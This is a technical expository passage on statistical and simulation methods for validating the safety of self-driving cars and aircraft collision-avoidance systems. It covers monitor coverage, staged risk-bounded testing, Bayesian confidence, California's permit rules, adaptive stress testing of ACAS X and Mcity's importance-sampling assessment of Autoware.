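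### How a safer controller can make a less safe car

A software monitor can become less effective as the main controller improves, even though it does not get bored. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car.

Let H be the number of times per kilometre that the controller would crash without help, and c the monitor's *coverage*, the share of those crashes that it prevents. The crash rate of the whole car is then

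H × (1 − c).

With this formula, it seems that developers could estimate a rare crash rate with far less driving than it takes to measure it directly, because they would only need to measure how often the controller creates hazards and what share of them the monitor handles. If the controller creates a hazard once in 100,000 kilometres and the monitor handles 99 per cent of hazards, the car would crash once in ten million kilometres. After retraining the controller, developers could measure H alone only if c stayed the same, and c depends on which hazards the controller creates.

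Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor program, which did not use machine learning, tracked objects ahead with lidar and applied emergency braking when the car got too close. The team first tested each version of the network without the monitor on 2,400 simulated trips in four kinds of traffic. They then replayed each trip and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard.

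The fifth version was the safest controller when driving alone, and the second was the next safest. With the monitor switched on, their order reversed in all four kinds of traffic:

| Traffic | Version 2 alone, crashes per km | Coverage | Version 2 with monitor | Version 5 alone, crashes per km | Coverage | Version 5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
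| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did. A developer who measured the monitor's coverage with version 2 and assumed it was the same for version 5 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39 per cent.

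Suppose, for example, that a controller creates 100 hazards over some distance. In 80 of them the car approaches a large object straight ahead, and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of these crashes. In the other 20, something comes from the side, and the monitor prevents only 20 per cent.

| | Hazards ahead | Hazards from the side | Total hazards | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 76% | 8 + 16 = 24 |
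| Training removes hazards ahead | 20 | 20 | 40 | 55% | 2 + 16 = 18 |
| Training also adds hazards from the side | 20 | 30 | 50 | 48% | 2 + 24 = 26 |

Coverage falls in both cases because the controller has learned to avoid the hazards that the monitor handled well. That alone can't make the car less safe, as the second row shows. If the monitor's success with each type of hazard stays the same, the car becomes less safe only when training adds hazards that the monitor tends to miss. Even then, the total number of hazards can fall by half, so a developer who looked only at the controller would see a large improvement.

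The experiment shows that this reversal can happen, but not how often. The simulated car was very immature, crashing at least once every few kilometres even in its best version. All five versions came from one course of training, and Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error for the differences between them. Their method also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, for example by braking so hard that the car is hit from behind. They present the result as a warning against assuming that a monitor's coverage stays constant.

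A human monitor can catch a smaller share of dangerous moments even if the mix of hazards stays the same, because people watch less carefully when failures become rarer. Suppose an update halves the number of dangerous moments, but the safety driver now misses 25 per cent of them instead of 10. Half as many dangerous moments, missed 2.5 times as often, raise the crash rate by a quarter (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25).

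Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together whenever they change the controller. This takes much more work than testing each part separately, and developers change learned driving software often.

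## Limiting the harm a test programme may do

Retesting a self-driving car on public roads after every change puts more people at risk because it takes more driving. Developers can run a *risk-bounded test*, limiting its size or content to keep the harm it may do under a stated bound. But they have to set the limit before they know how dangerous the car is.

### A budget for each stage

Suppose a test fleet has driven one million miles without a crash. By the 3/n rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on its crash rate is three per million miles. If the developers accept at most 0.3 expected crashes in the next stage, they can allow it 100,000 miles. If the fleet also drives those miles without a crash, the bound falls and the next stage can be a little longer.

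| Stage | Crash-free miles so far | Upper bound, crashes per million miles | Miles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 3.00 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 million | 2.73 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 million | 1.27 | 236,000 |
| 30 | 15.9 million | 0.19 | 1.6 million |
| 59 | 252 million | 0.012 | 25 million |

Each crash-free stage lets the total distance grow by a tenth. It takes 59 stages to reach 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated is needed to show that autonomous cars kill no more often than human drivers. Each stage stays within its limit, but together the limits allow 59 × 0.3 = 17.7 expected crashes.

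Shorter stages barely reduce the total number of expected crashes. However finely the developers divide the programme, that total is at least 3 × ln 275, or about 16.9, as the programme grows from 1 million to 275 million miles, so a limit on each stage doesn't limit the whole programme. If they applied the limit of 0.3 to the whole programme instead, it would have to end at about 1.1 million miles, shortly after it started.

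These figures are allowances, not predictions. The true crash rate may be far below the bound, and a programme that stops at its first crash would not reach 18 crashes.

Checking the bound repeatedly also makes an unsafe fleet more likely to pass if testing continues after a failure. A fleet slightly deadlier than human drivers has almost a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If developers may continue after one death to 435 million miles, the distance then required, the fleet's overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6 per cent. Fixing the software and restarting the count is riskier still. If ten versions are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent.

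### Counting what engineers already know

A test programme could move faster if engineers could count what they learned before the road test, for example from simulations. Bayesian inference lets them express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few engineers could justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior they choose.

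*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. In the version in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), engineers state a goal ε for the failure rate per mile and their confidence θ that the car already meets it. They also assume a tiny minimum failure rate, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the car.

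Suppose the engineers want to claim that the failure rate is at most p, which is higher than ε. After n miles without a failure, the worst case has only two possible rates. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, no better than the goal. Otherwise it is just above p, which is too high but harder to rule out with a clean record than any higher rate. The confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

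In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that. Engineers who are 90 per cent confident of meeting the goal start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Roughly doubling the odds takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the classical method. Engineers who are 10 per cent confident start at 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles, more than the classical method requires.

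The saving depends on justifying, before a car is tested on public roads, 90 per cent confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple, well-verified safety monitors could support such confidence. Terrosi and colleagues' experiment weakens that argument, because a monitor's coverage can fall when developers retrain the controller it checks.

The method also requires a lot of driving after a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a longer paper on the same approach, considers a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. After one death, classical statistics requires 243 million miles to support that claim, while the conservative method with 90 per cent prior confidence requires 3.9 billion.

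### Letting a clean record set the pace

Developers can start a small trial of a car without first proving that it will be safe over its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. About a thousand test flights provide little evidence about the tens of millions that a successful model will make, but they may justify six months of service with a few aircraft. Those six months then provide evidence for another six with a larger fleet.

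Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this idea into a calculation in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Their *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which the chance of having no mishap stays above a chosen level. It depends on how much the system has already operated without a mishap, and on the prior probability P that its design has no dangerous fault at all. For a 95 per cent chance of no mishap, the horizon is:

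| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Horizon, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| About 95% | 100 |

The calculation assumes the worst about any fault that exists. If the next stage is five times as long as past operation, the worst fault has roughly a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden so far and a more than 80 per cent chance of causing a mishap during the next stage. A more frequent fault would probably have been noticed already, and a rarer one would be less likely to do harm in the next stage.

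This approach does limit the risk from the whole programme. If P is 92 per cent, the chance of a mishap caused by the design can't exceed 8 per cent however long the system operates, because there is a 92 per cent chance that the design has no fault to cause one. But that limit depends entirely on the prior belief, so if P is too high, every later stage will be too large. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much a small doubt matters. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that the risk per mission is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000.

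A growing fleet uses up the horizon quickly. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. A horizon of five times that exposure allows another 600 vehicle-months, enough to keep the same five vehicles running for ten years. If ten new vehicles join every month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

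Bishop and colleagues think the method best suits vehicles with simple jobs in closed places such as mines, where a simple safety monitor might plausibly have no dangerous faults. For cars in traffic, they replace "no dangerous faults" with a very low accident rate, which works only for a short early period. In their example, one test car could run for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the third. These 13 vehicle-months would justify 39 more, or just over four months with nine cars.

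A single mishap destroys all the confidence built up in this way. Bishop and colleagues think this loss is reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million km.

### Trying only settings that look safe

Developers can also limit what they test. An engineer who tunes a flying robot has to try different settings, and some of them may crash it. The SafeOpt algorithm searches for the best settings while trying only those it classifies as safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to use it on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

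The algorithm uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ of how well each setting will perform and an uncertainty σ, which is larger for settings unlike those already tried. It then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate a cautious estimate, μ − βσ, for every setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2.
2. Keep only the settings whose cautious estimate is at or above a safety limit.
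3. Among these, find the settings that might be the best of all and those that might show further settings to be safe. Try the most uncertain one.
4. Update the model with the result.

The search needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues began with a stable but sluggish controller for a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm could adjust two numbers that set how strongly the drone reacted to its position and speed. It chose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre.

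After 30 trials the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without trying any setting below the safety limit. An ordinary search algorithm would have started with an unstable combination. But 30 trials without a violation are, by themselves, consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5 per cent, so the case for safety depends on the model.

The model assumes that performance changes smoothly, so that similar settings give similar results. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examine this assumption in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* and find two problems. First, most implementations set β to a rule-of-thumb value, such as 2, which loses the mathematical guarantee. Second, a valid β requires an upper limit on a quantity that roughly measures how large and irregular the performance function is, and engineers have no reliable way to work out that limit.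 In simulations, setting the limit too low led to significant safety violations. If it is set very high, the algorithm can get stuck with no new settings it is allowed to try (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024)).

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on the largest possible measurement error and the fastest rate at which performance can change, which engineers are more likely to know. Suppose a setting scores 10 points above the limit, the error is at most 2 points, and performance changes by at most 100 points per unit of the setting. The algorithm can then safely move up to (10 − 2)/100 = 0.08 units away. The guarantee is easy to check, but it fails if either number is wrong. Occasional very large measurement errors also led the standard algorithms to break the safety limit in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025).

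The drone flew with no one around to react to it. Among people, performance may not change smoothly. A delivery robot's performance might barely change as its braking gets harder, until the robot stops so suddenly that someone behind trips over it.

### Updates, new cities and people who adapt

All these methods assume that the next stage will resemble the earlier ones, which may not hold after a software update or a move to a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studies how insurers should price robotaxi insurance and treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk. Even for cities where Waymo's robotaxis already operated, Jang's model gave each city's own crash record a weight of only 12 to 46 per cent, with the rest going to broader experience.

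Throwing away the old record would be wasteful, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates how much of it developers can reuse. In its example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The extra distance needed to make the same claim after an update or a move depends on how sure the engineers are that the new situation is no worse:

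| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1 per cent doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one requires 19 million miles of driving. If the engineers are only 80 per cent confident that it is, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This is because they started the first test 90 per cent confident of meeting the goal, but for the new version they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

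Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply similar reasoning to a change of season in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, 1,000 traffic situations handled without failure in winter replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the engineers are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. They keep the software fixed and leave software updates to future work.

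Poor records can also make a bound too optimistic. A log might record that a car's safety monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not how many were missed hazards and how many were false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

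People can change a test car's crash rate by behaving differently around it, even if the car stays the same. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 1,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in one of every 10,000 such cases. It then hits someone once every 10 million miles. If people learn that these cars nearly always stop and begin to step out five times as often, the car hits someone once every 2 million miles.

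Bishop and colleagues expect traffic to change as self-driving cars become more common, and suggest it may become safer for those cars. Either way, small early stages can't fully show how people will behave around a large fleet. Expanding a fleet in stages limits the harm from existing faults, but the expansion can create new hazards, as happened when delivery robots jammed in Chicago.

### California's permits

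California licenses self-driving vehicles in stages. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV (2026), in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also opened the state's roads to self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds. In August, Aurora and Kodiak obtained the first permits to test these trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

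These distances don't correspond to any reasonable crash rate. A car that drove all 100,000 test miles without a crash could still crash as often as once every 33,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 15 times the benchmark used earlier for human drivers, one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. A car would need to drive 39 times the required distance without a reported injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than human drivers'.

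Even that comparison is too favourable, because a safety driver is present for half of the miles. The first phase measures how safe the car and driver are together, and the second removes the driver. A first phase without incidents could mean that the software drives well or that the driver kept correcting its mistakes. The Tempe crash showed that a driver can also fail to intervene.

The required distances are also minimums. They ensure that the DMV gets some evidence, but they don't limit the harm testing may do, because a company can drive as far as it likes within its permit.

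The stronger requirement is the safety case, which has to cover at least 14 topics. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the DMV evaluates the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before approving deployment, the DMV has to find that the testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury, but the rules don't define the term. Manufacturers also need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, and getting one can require more test miles.

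The DMV can also restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. A risk-bounded programme needs these tools, but the DMV can use them after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

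A numerical budget based on mileage alone would be too strict for a commercial service. After 100,000 crash-free miles, a limit of 0.3 expected crashes would allow only 10,000 more miles, and 100 taxis driving 100 miles a day would use those up in one day. To justify a larger fleet on a stated risk, the DMV would have to say how many crashes it would accept, and manufacturers would have to quantify the confidence that their safety cases support.

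## Simulated encounters made dangerous on purpose: ACAS X and Mcity

A developer could safely estimate its cars' crash rate in simulation before putting them on public roads, but crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on real roads. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, note that a convincing test can take hundreds of billions of miles, while Waymo's simulations, the most extensive at the time, had covered 15 billion.

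Two research programmes get round this by making simulated pilots or drivers behave dangerously far more often than real ones do. Engineers working on ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, used a search algorithm to find the most likely ways for it to fail. Researchers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for self-driving cars, make dangerous manoeuvres more common by a known factor, then correct for that factor to estimate how often a car would crash.

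### From TCAS to ACAS X

Airliners and large cargo aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft, and about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision it tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. When both aircraft have it, the two systems exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots the same way. TCAS relies on the pilot to react, unlike Auto GCAS, which takes control of the aircraft.

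The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which would give many more unnecessary alerts in denser traffic. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which ACAS X halved the number of alerts and reduced near mid-air collisions by 17 to 54 per cent, depending on the set of encounters. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, about 3.6 in every 10,000 still ended this way with ACAS X.

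Lee and colleagues belonged to the team that validated ACAS X, and they wanted to know what went wrong in those remaining cases.

### A search that pays for unlikely moves

In *adaptive stress testing*, an algorithm controls random parts of a simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or other aircraft, and searches for cases where the system fails. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the algorithm controlled only what the pilots chose to do. Once a pilot began to follow an instruction to climb or descend, the algorithm could still make the aircraft turn or change speed.

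A search for failures alone would produce useless results, because another aircraft can always swerve into yours at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore reward the algorithm for failures that are likely:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step of the flight | log p, where p is the likelihood of what the pilots just did |
| If the flight ends in a near collision | A fixed bonus |
| If it ends without one | −d, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft |

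Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a more likely sequence of events gets a higher score. Suppose one near collision needs three unusual manoeuvres with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and another needs two with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The first scores 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 and the second 2 × ln 0.01 = −9.2, so the first ranks higher, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, since a miss of 600 feet scores better than one of 6,000.

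The safety game used to build a shield also treats the surroundings as an opponent, but it lets that opponent make any move the model permits without penalty, whereas here unlikely moves lower the score.

ACAS X came to the team as a finished program whose internal state they could not read or save. They controlled the simulation through *seeds*, numbers that determine what a random-number generator produces. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight. The search, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, goes like this:

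1. Start from a fixed encounter between aircraft.
2. At each step, pick either a new random seed or one that the search has already tried at this point. New seeds become available only gradually, so that the search can learn which of the old ones work well.
3. Among the old seeds, pick the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed here, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried.
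4. On reaching a point it has never visited, finish the flight with random seeds.
5. Update the averages for every choice made along the way, and start again.

For each two-aircraft encounter, the team ran 2,000 such flights of up to 50 steps and kept the one with the highest reward.

### What the search found in ACAS X

The team first tested ACAS X alone, then searched for encounters in which it failed and TCAS did not, and finally for the reverse:

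| Search | Encounters searched | Encounters with a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions at all in the same computing time.

Many of the failures came from bad timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so a pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft by the time the climb began, and climbed towards it.

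The three-aircraft search exposed a design flaw. The systems coordinate in pairs, with one aircraft of each pair climbing and the other descending. In rare cases, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, and ACAS X commanded the same vertical speed for all of them. They kept closing in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

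In one encounter, ACAS X created a danger between two aircraft that were heading towards each other's altitude at over 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which gave no instruction, they passed safely. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then gave a stronger instruction in the same direction, which brought them back together. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ACAS X's late alerts, but alerting late is also how it avoids some unnecessary alerts. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same trade-off.

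### Why the search gives no crash rate

The algorithm found a way to make ACAS X fail from 18 of the 100 starting positions, which doesn't mean that the system fails 18 per cent of the time. Those positions were already dangerous, and in the three-aircraft tests all the aircraft were heading for the same point. To calculate a failure rate, the team would have to add up the probabilities of every path that ends in a near collision, but the search looks only for the most likely one. If the search finds no such path, one may still exist.

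For the same reason, the comparison with TCAS is weaker than it looks. The team kept the ten best paths for each encounter, which yielded 39 near collisions for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X, but several of those paths could be variants of one failure. Engineers can use the search to find what to fix, but the 75 million random encounters are much better evidence of which system is safer.

The search can also find only failures that the simulation allows. The simulated pilots always obeyed after their delay, so the team could not find failures caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction. The simulation also left out the earlier warnings that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres would be even less likely in reality.

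Developers of self-driving software use similar searches. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. Foresee then reruns the few seconds around each near miss with a different vehicle or a random change in another driver's steering. It found more than twice as many failures as picking moments at random, and 38 per cent more than an existing failure predictor. But it doesn't weight each change by how often real drivers would behave that way, so developers still have to judge which failures matter.

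### Turning extra crashes into a rate

Mcity's method is importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in front of the test car in 1 of every 10,000 tests, and 5 per cent of these cut-ins cause a crash. The true crash rate is then 5 in a million tests. The researchers could instead make the simulated driver cut in during one test in ten:

| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
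| Tests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut-ins, on average | 1 | 1,000 |
| Crashes, on average | 0.05 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimated crashes per million tests | 5 | 5 |

The weight is the true probability of the cut-in divided by its probability in the test, or 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. Fifty crashes with this weight count as 0.05 crashes in 10,000 tests, or 5 crashes per million tests. Ordinary simulation gives the same answer on average, but 10,000 tests would usually produce no crash at all. Producing 50 crashes would take ten million tests, so importance sampling is 1,000 times faster here.

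In general, if x is everything that the other drivers do in one test, P(x) its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated crash rate after n tests is

(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all tests that ended in a crash.

This estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for everything that can happen in real traffic and cause a crash.

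A test's weight is the product of the ratios for all its manoeuvres, so if the researchers alter the probabilities of too many manoeuvres, a few tests with huge weights could decide the result. Suppose they raise the probability of each of 20 manoeuvres from 25 to 50 per cent. Each manoeuvre that happens multiplies the weight by 0.5, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 1.5. The weight of a single test could then be anything from about one-millionth to more than 3,000.

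### How Mcity models drivers

Importance sampling requires the true probability of each manoeuvre, so it depends on a good model of ordinary traffic. For their 2021 highway simulation, Feng and colleagues used recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan. They counted how often drivers changed lanes or accelerated by various amounts at given speeds and distances from other cars. The simulation then picked a manoeuvre for each driver every second, using those frequencies as probabilities.

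This works for ordinary driving, but such recordings contain too few crashes to show how they happen. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a neural network on traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. When the network's prediction would lead to a collision, a second program usually corrects it but sometimes lets it stand. The simulated drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. The researchers set the share of collisions that the program lets through to fit the real crash data, so the close match is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic.

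The latest version also includes human error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can cause, for example, a dangerous cut-in or a collision at a roundabout. They run the simulation repeatedly, adjusting how often each kind of error occurs until the crashes match real statistics.

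The traffic runs on TeraSim, an open-source simulator in which each dangerous event has a triggering condition, a behaviour and a probability (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *TeraSim*). For example, a rear-end collision might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly. TeraSim can also add pedestrians who step into the road without warning, cyclists who swerve, and construction zones.

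### Choosing which driver causes trouble

To keep the weights under control, Mcity's researchers alter the behaviour of only one driver at a time, and only at dangerous moments. For every manoeuvre that a nearby driver could make, the simulation calculates

criticality = probability that a real driver would do it × probability that it would lead to a crash with the test car.

It adds up these values for each driver and makes the driver with the highest total the challenger. The challenger then makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than a real driver would, while everyone else drives normally. In the 2021 highway tests, this changed less than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near the test car. Even so, it reduced the number of tests needed, compared with ordinary simulation, by a factor of 500 for one test car and 6,000 for another.

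To calculate the chance of a crash, the simulation has to predict how the test car will react. The researchers treat that car as a black box, so they use a standard driver model to predict its reactions. Feng and colleagues explain that an inaccurate model makes the test less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average over many repetitions, but a single test can still give a misleading result.

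Suppose the car in the cut-in example has a second fault, in a situation that the stand-in handles safely. The simulation leaves that situation at its natural frequency, where the fault causes another 5 crashes in a million tests, bringing the true total to 10 in a million. In 10,000 tests, there is a 96 per cent chance that the second fault causes no crash, and the researchers would then estimate about 5 in a million, half the true rate. If the fault did cause a crash, that crash would have a weight of about 1.1 and would raise the estimate to about 116 in a million. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually too low, and the researchers could not detect the error from the result alone.

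### How much faster the tests became

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how often the challenger should make its dangerous manoeuvre. They rewarded the network for making the estimated crash rate more precise. It would have learned little from training on all the data, because almost nothing dangerous happens in most of a drive. In a related experiment, the team trained a network only on the critical time steps, discarding the other 99.3 per cent.

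The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate with a margin of error of 30 per cent:

| Test | Ordinary simulation or driving | With the trained challenger | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Simulated car, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | About 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
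| Real car, Mcity's urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car drove on a real road among virtual cars, so a crash hurt nobody. The team calculated that it would have needed 21 million or 25 million ordinary tests, but did not drive them.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common on the simulated highway as in ordinary traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times faster because the weights varied so much from one crash to the next.

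To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulated tests. The weighted results matched those of the ordinary tests on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes. The comparison also showed that training the network another way produced crash rates that were too low. Developers of a very safe car may be unable to run so many ordinary tests, so they would have to rely on the method without this check. The check also compares one simulation with another, so it can't show whether the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

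### Fourteen driving skills

In October 2026, Mcity's researchers published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the open-source driving system Autoware. They first tested it in 14 common situations, much like a driving test. They had published an earlier version in May 2025.

For each situation, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared this with recordings of human drivers. They left out cases that needed almost no reaction and cases where nobody could have avoided a crash, and they included extra cases from the hardest part of the remaining range. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failure.

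Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It followed other cars safely, coped with cut-ins, with cars beside it that strayed into its lane and with stopped vehicles partly blocking the way, gave way to people at crosswalks and obeyed traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car straying into the lane | 51 | 71% |
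| Another car turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Car entering a roundabout that Autoware is already on | 74 | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The researchers deliberately chose more hard cases, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. Even so, a system that hits people in most of these crossings away from a crosswalk is not ready for the streets of Tempe, where Uber's safety drivers routinely met people crossing that way.

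A pass is harder to interpret. The researchers say that a car that passes every case has the skill with 95 per cent confidence, but their calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass all similar ones. Without this assumption, the evidence for the cut-in skill is 36 cases run three times, or 108 runs without a collision. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a collision in almost 3 per cent of such runs, even if the runs were independent.

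Autoware was also too cautious at times. When a car cut in, it overreacted about 81 per cent of the time, and it often waited several seconds after a person had left the crosswalk. Liu and colleagues count excessive caution as a safety problem because a car that brakes harder than others expect may be hit from behind.

### A thousand times the human crash rate

The researchers then had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, which has three roundabouts and six sets of traffic lights. Using importance sampling, they estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times per million miles, so Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times as high.

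To check the traffic model, Liu and colleagues simulated Mcity with only human drivers. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, and its mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's. But they had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors until the crashes matched real statistics, so the agreement mostly shows that the adjustment worked. A better check would be to predict the crash rate at a place whose crash data they had not used. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

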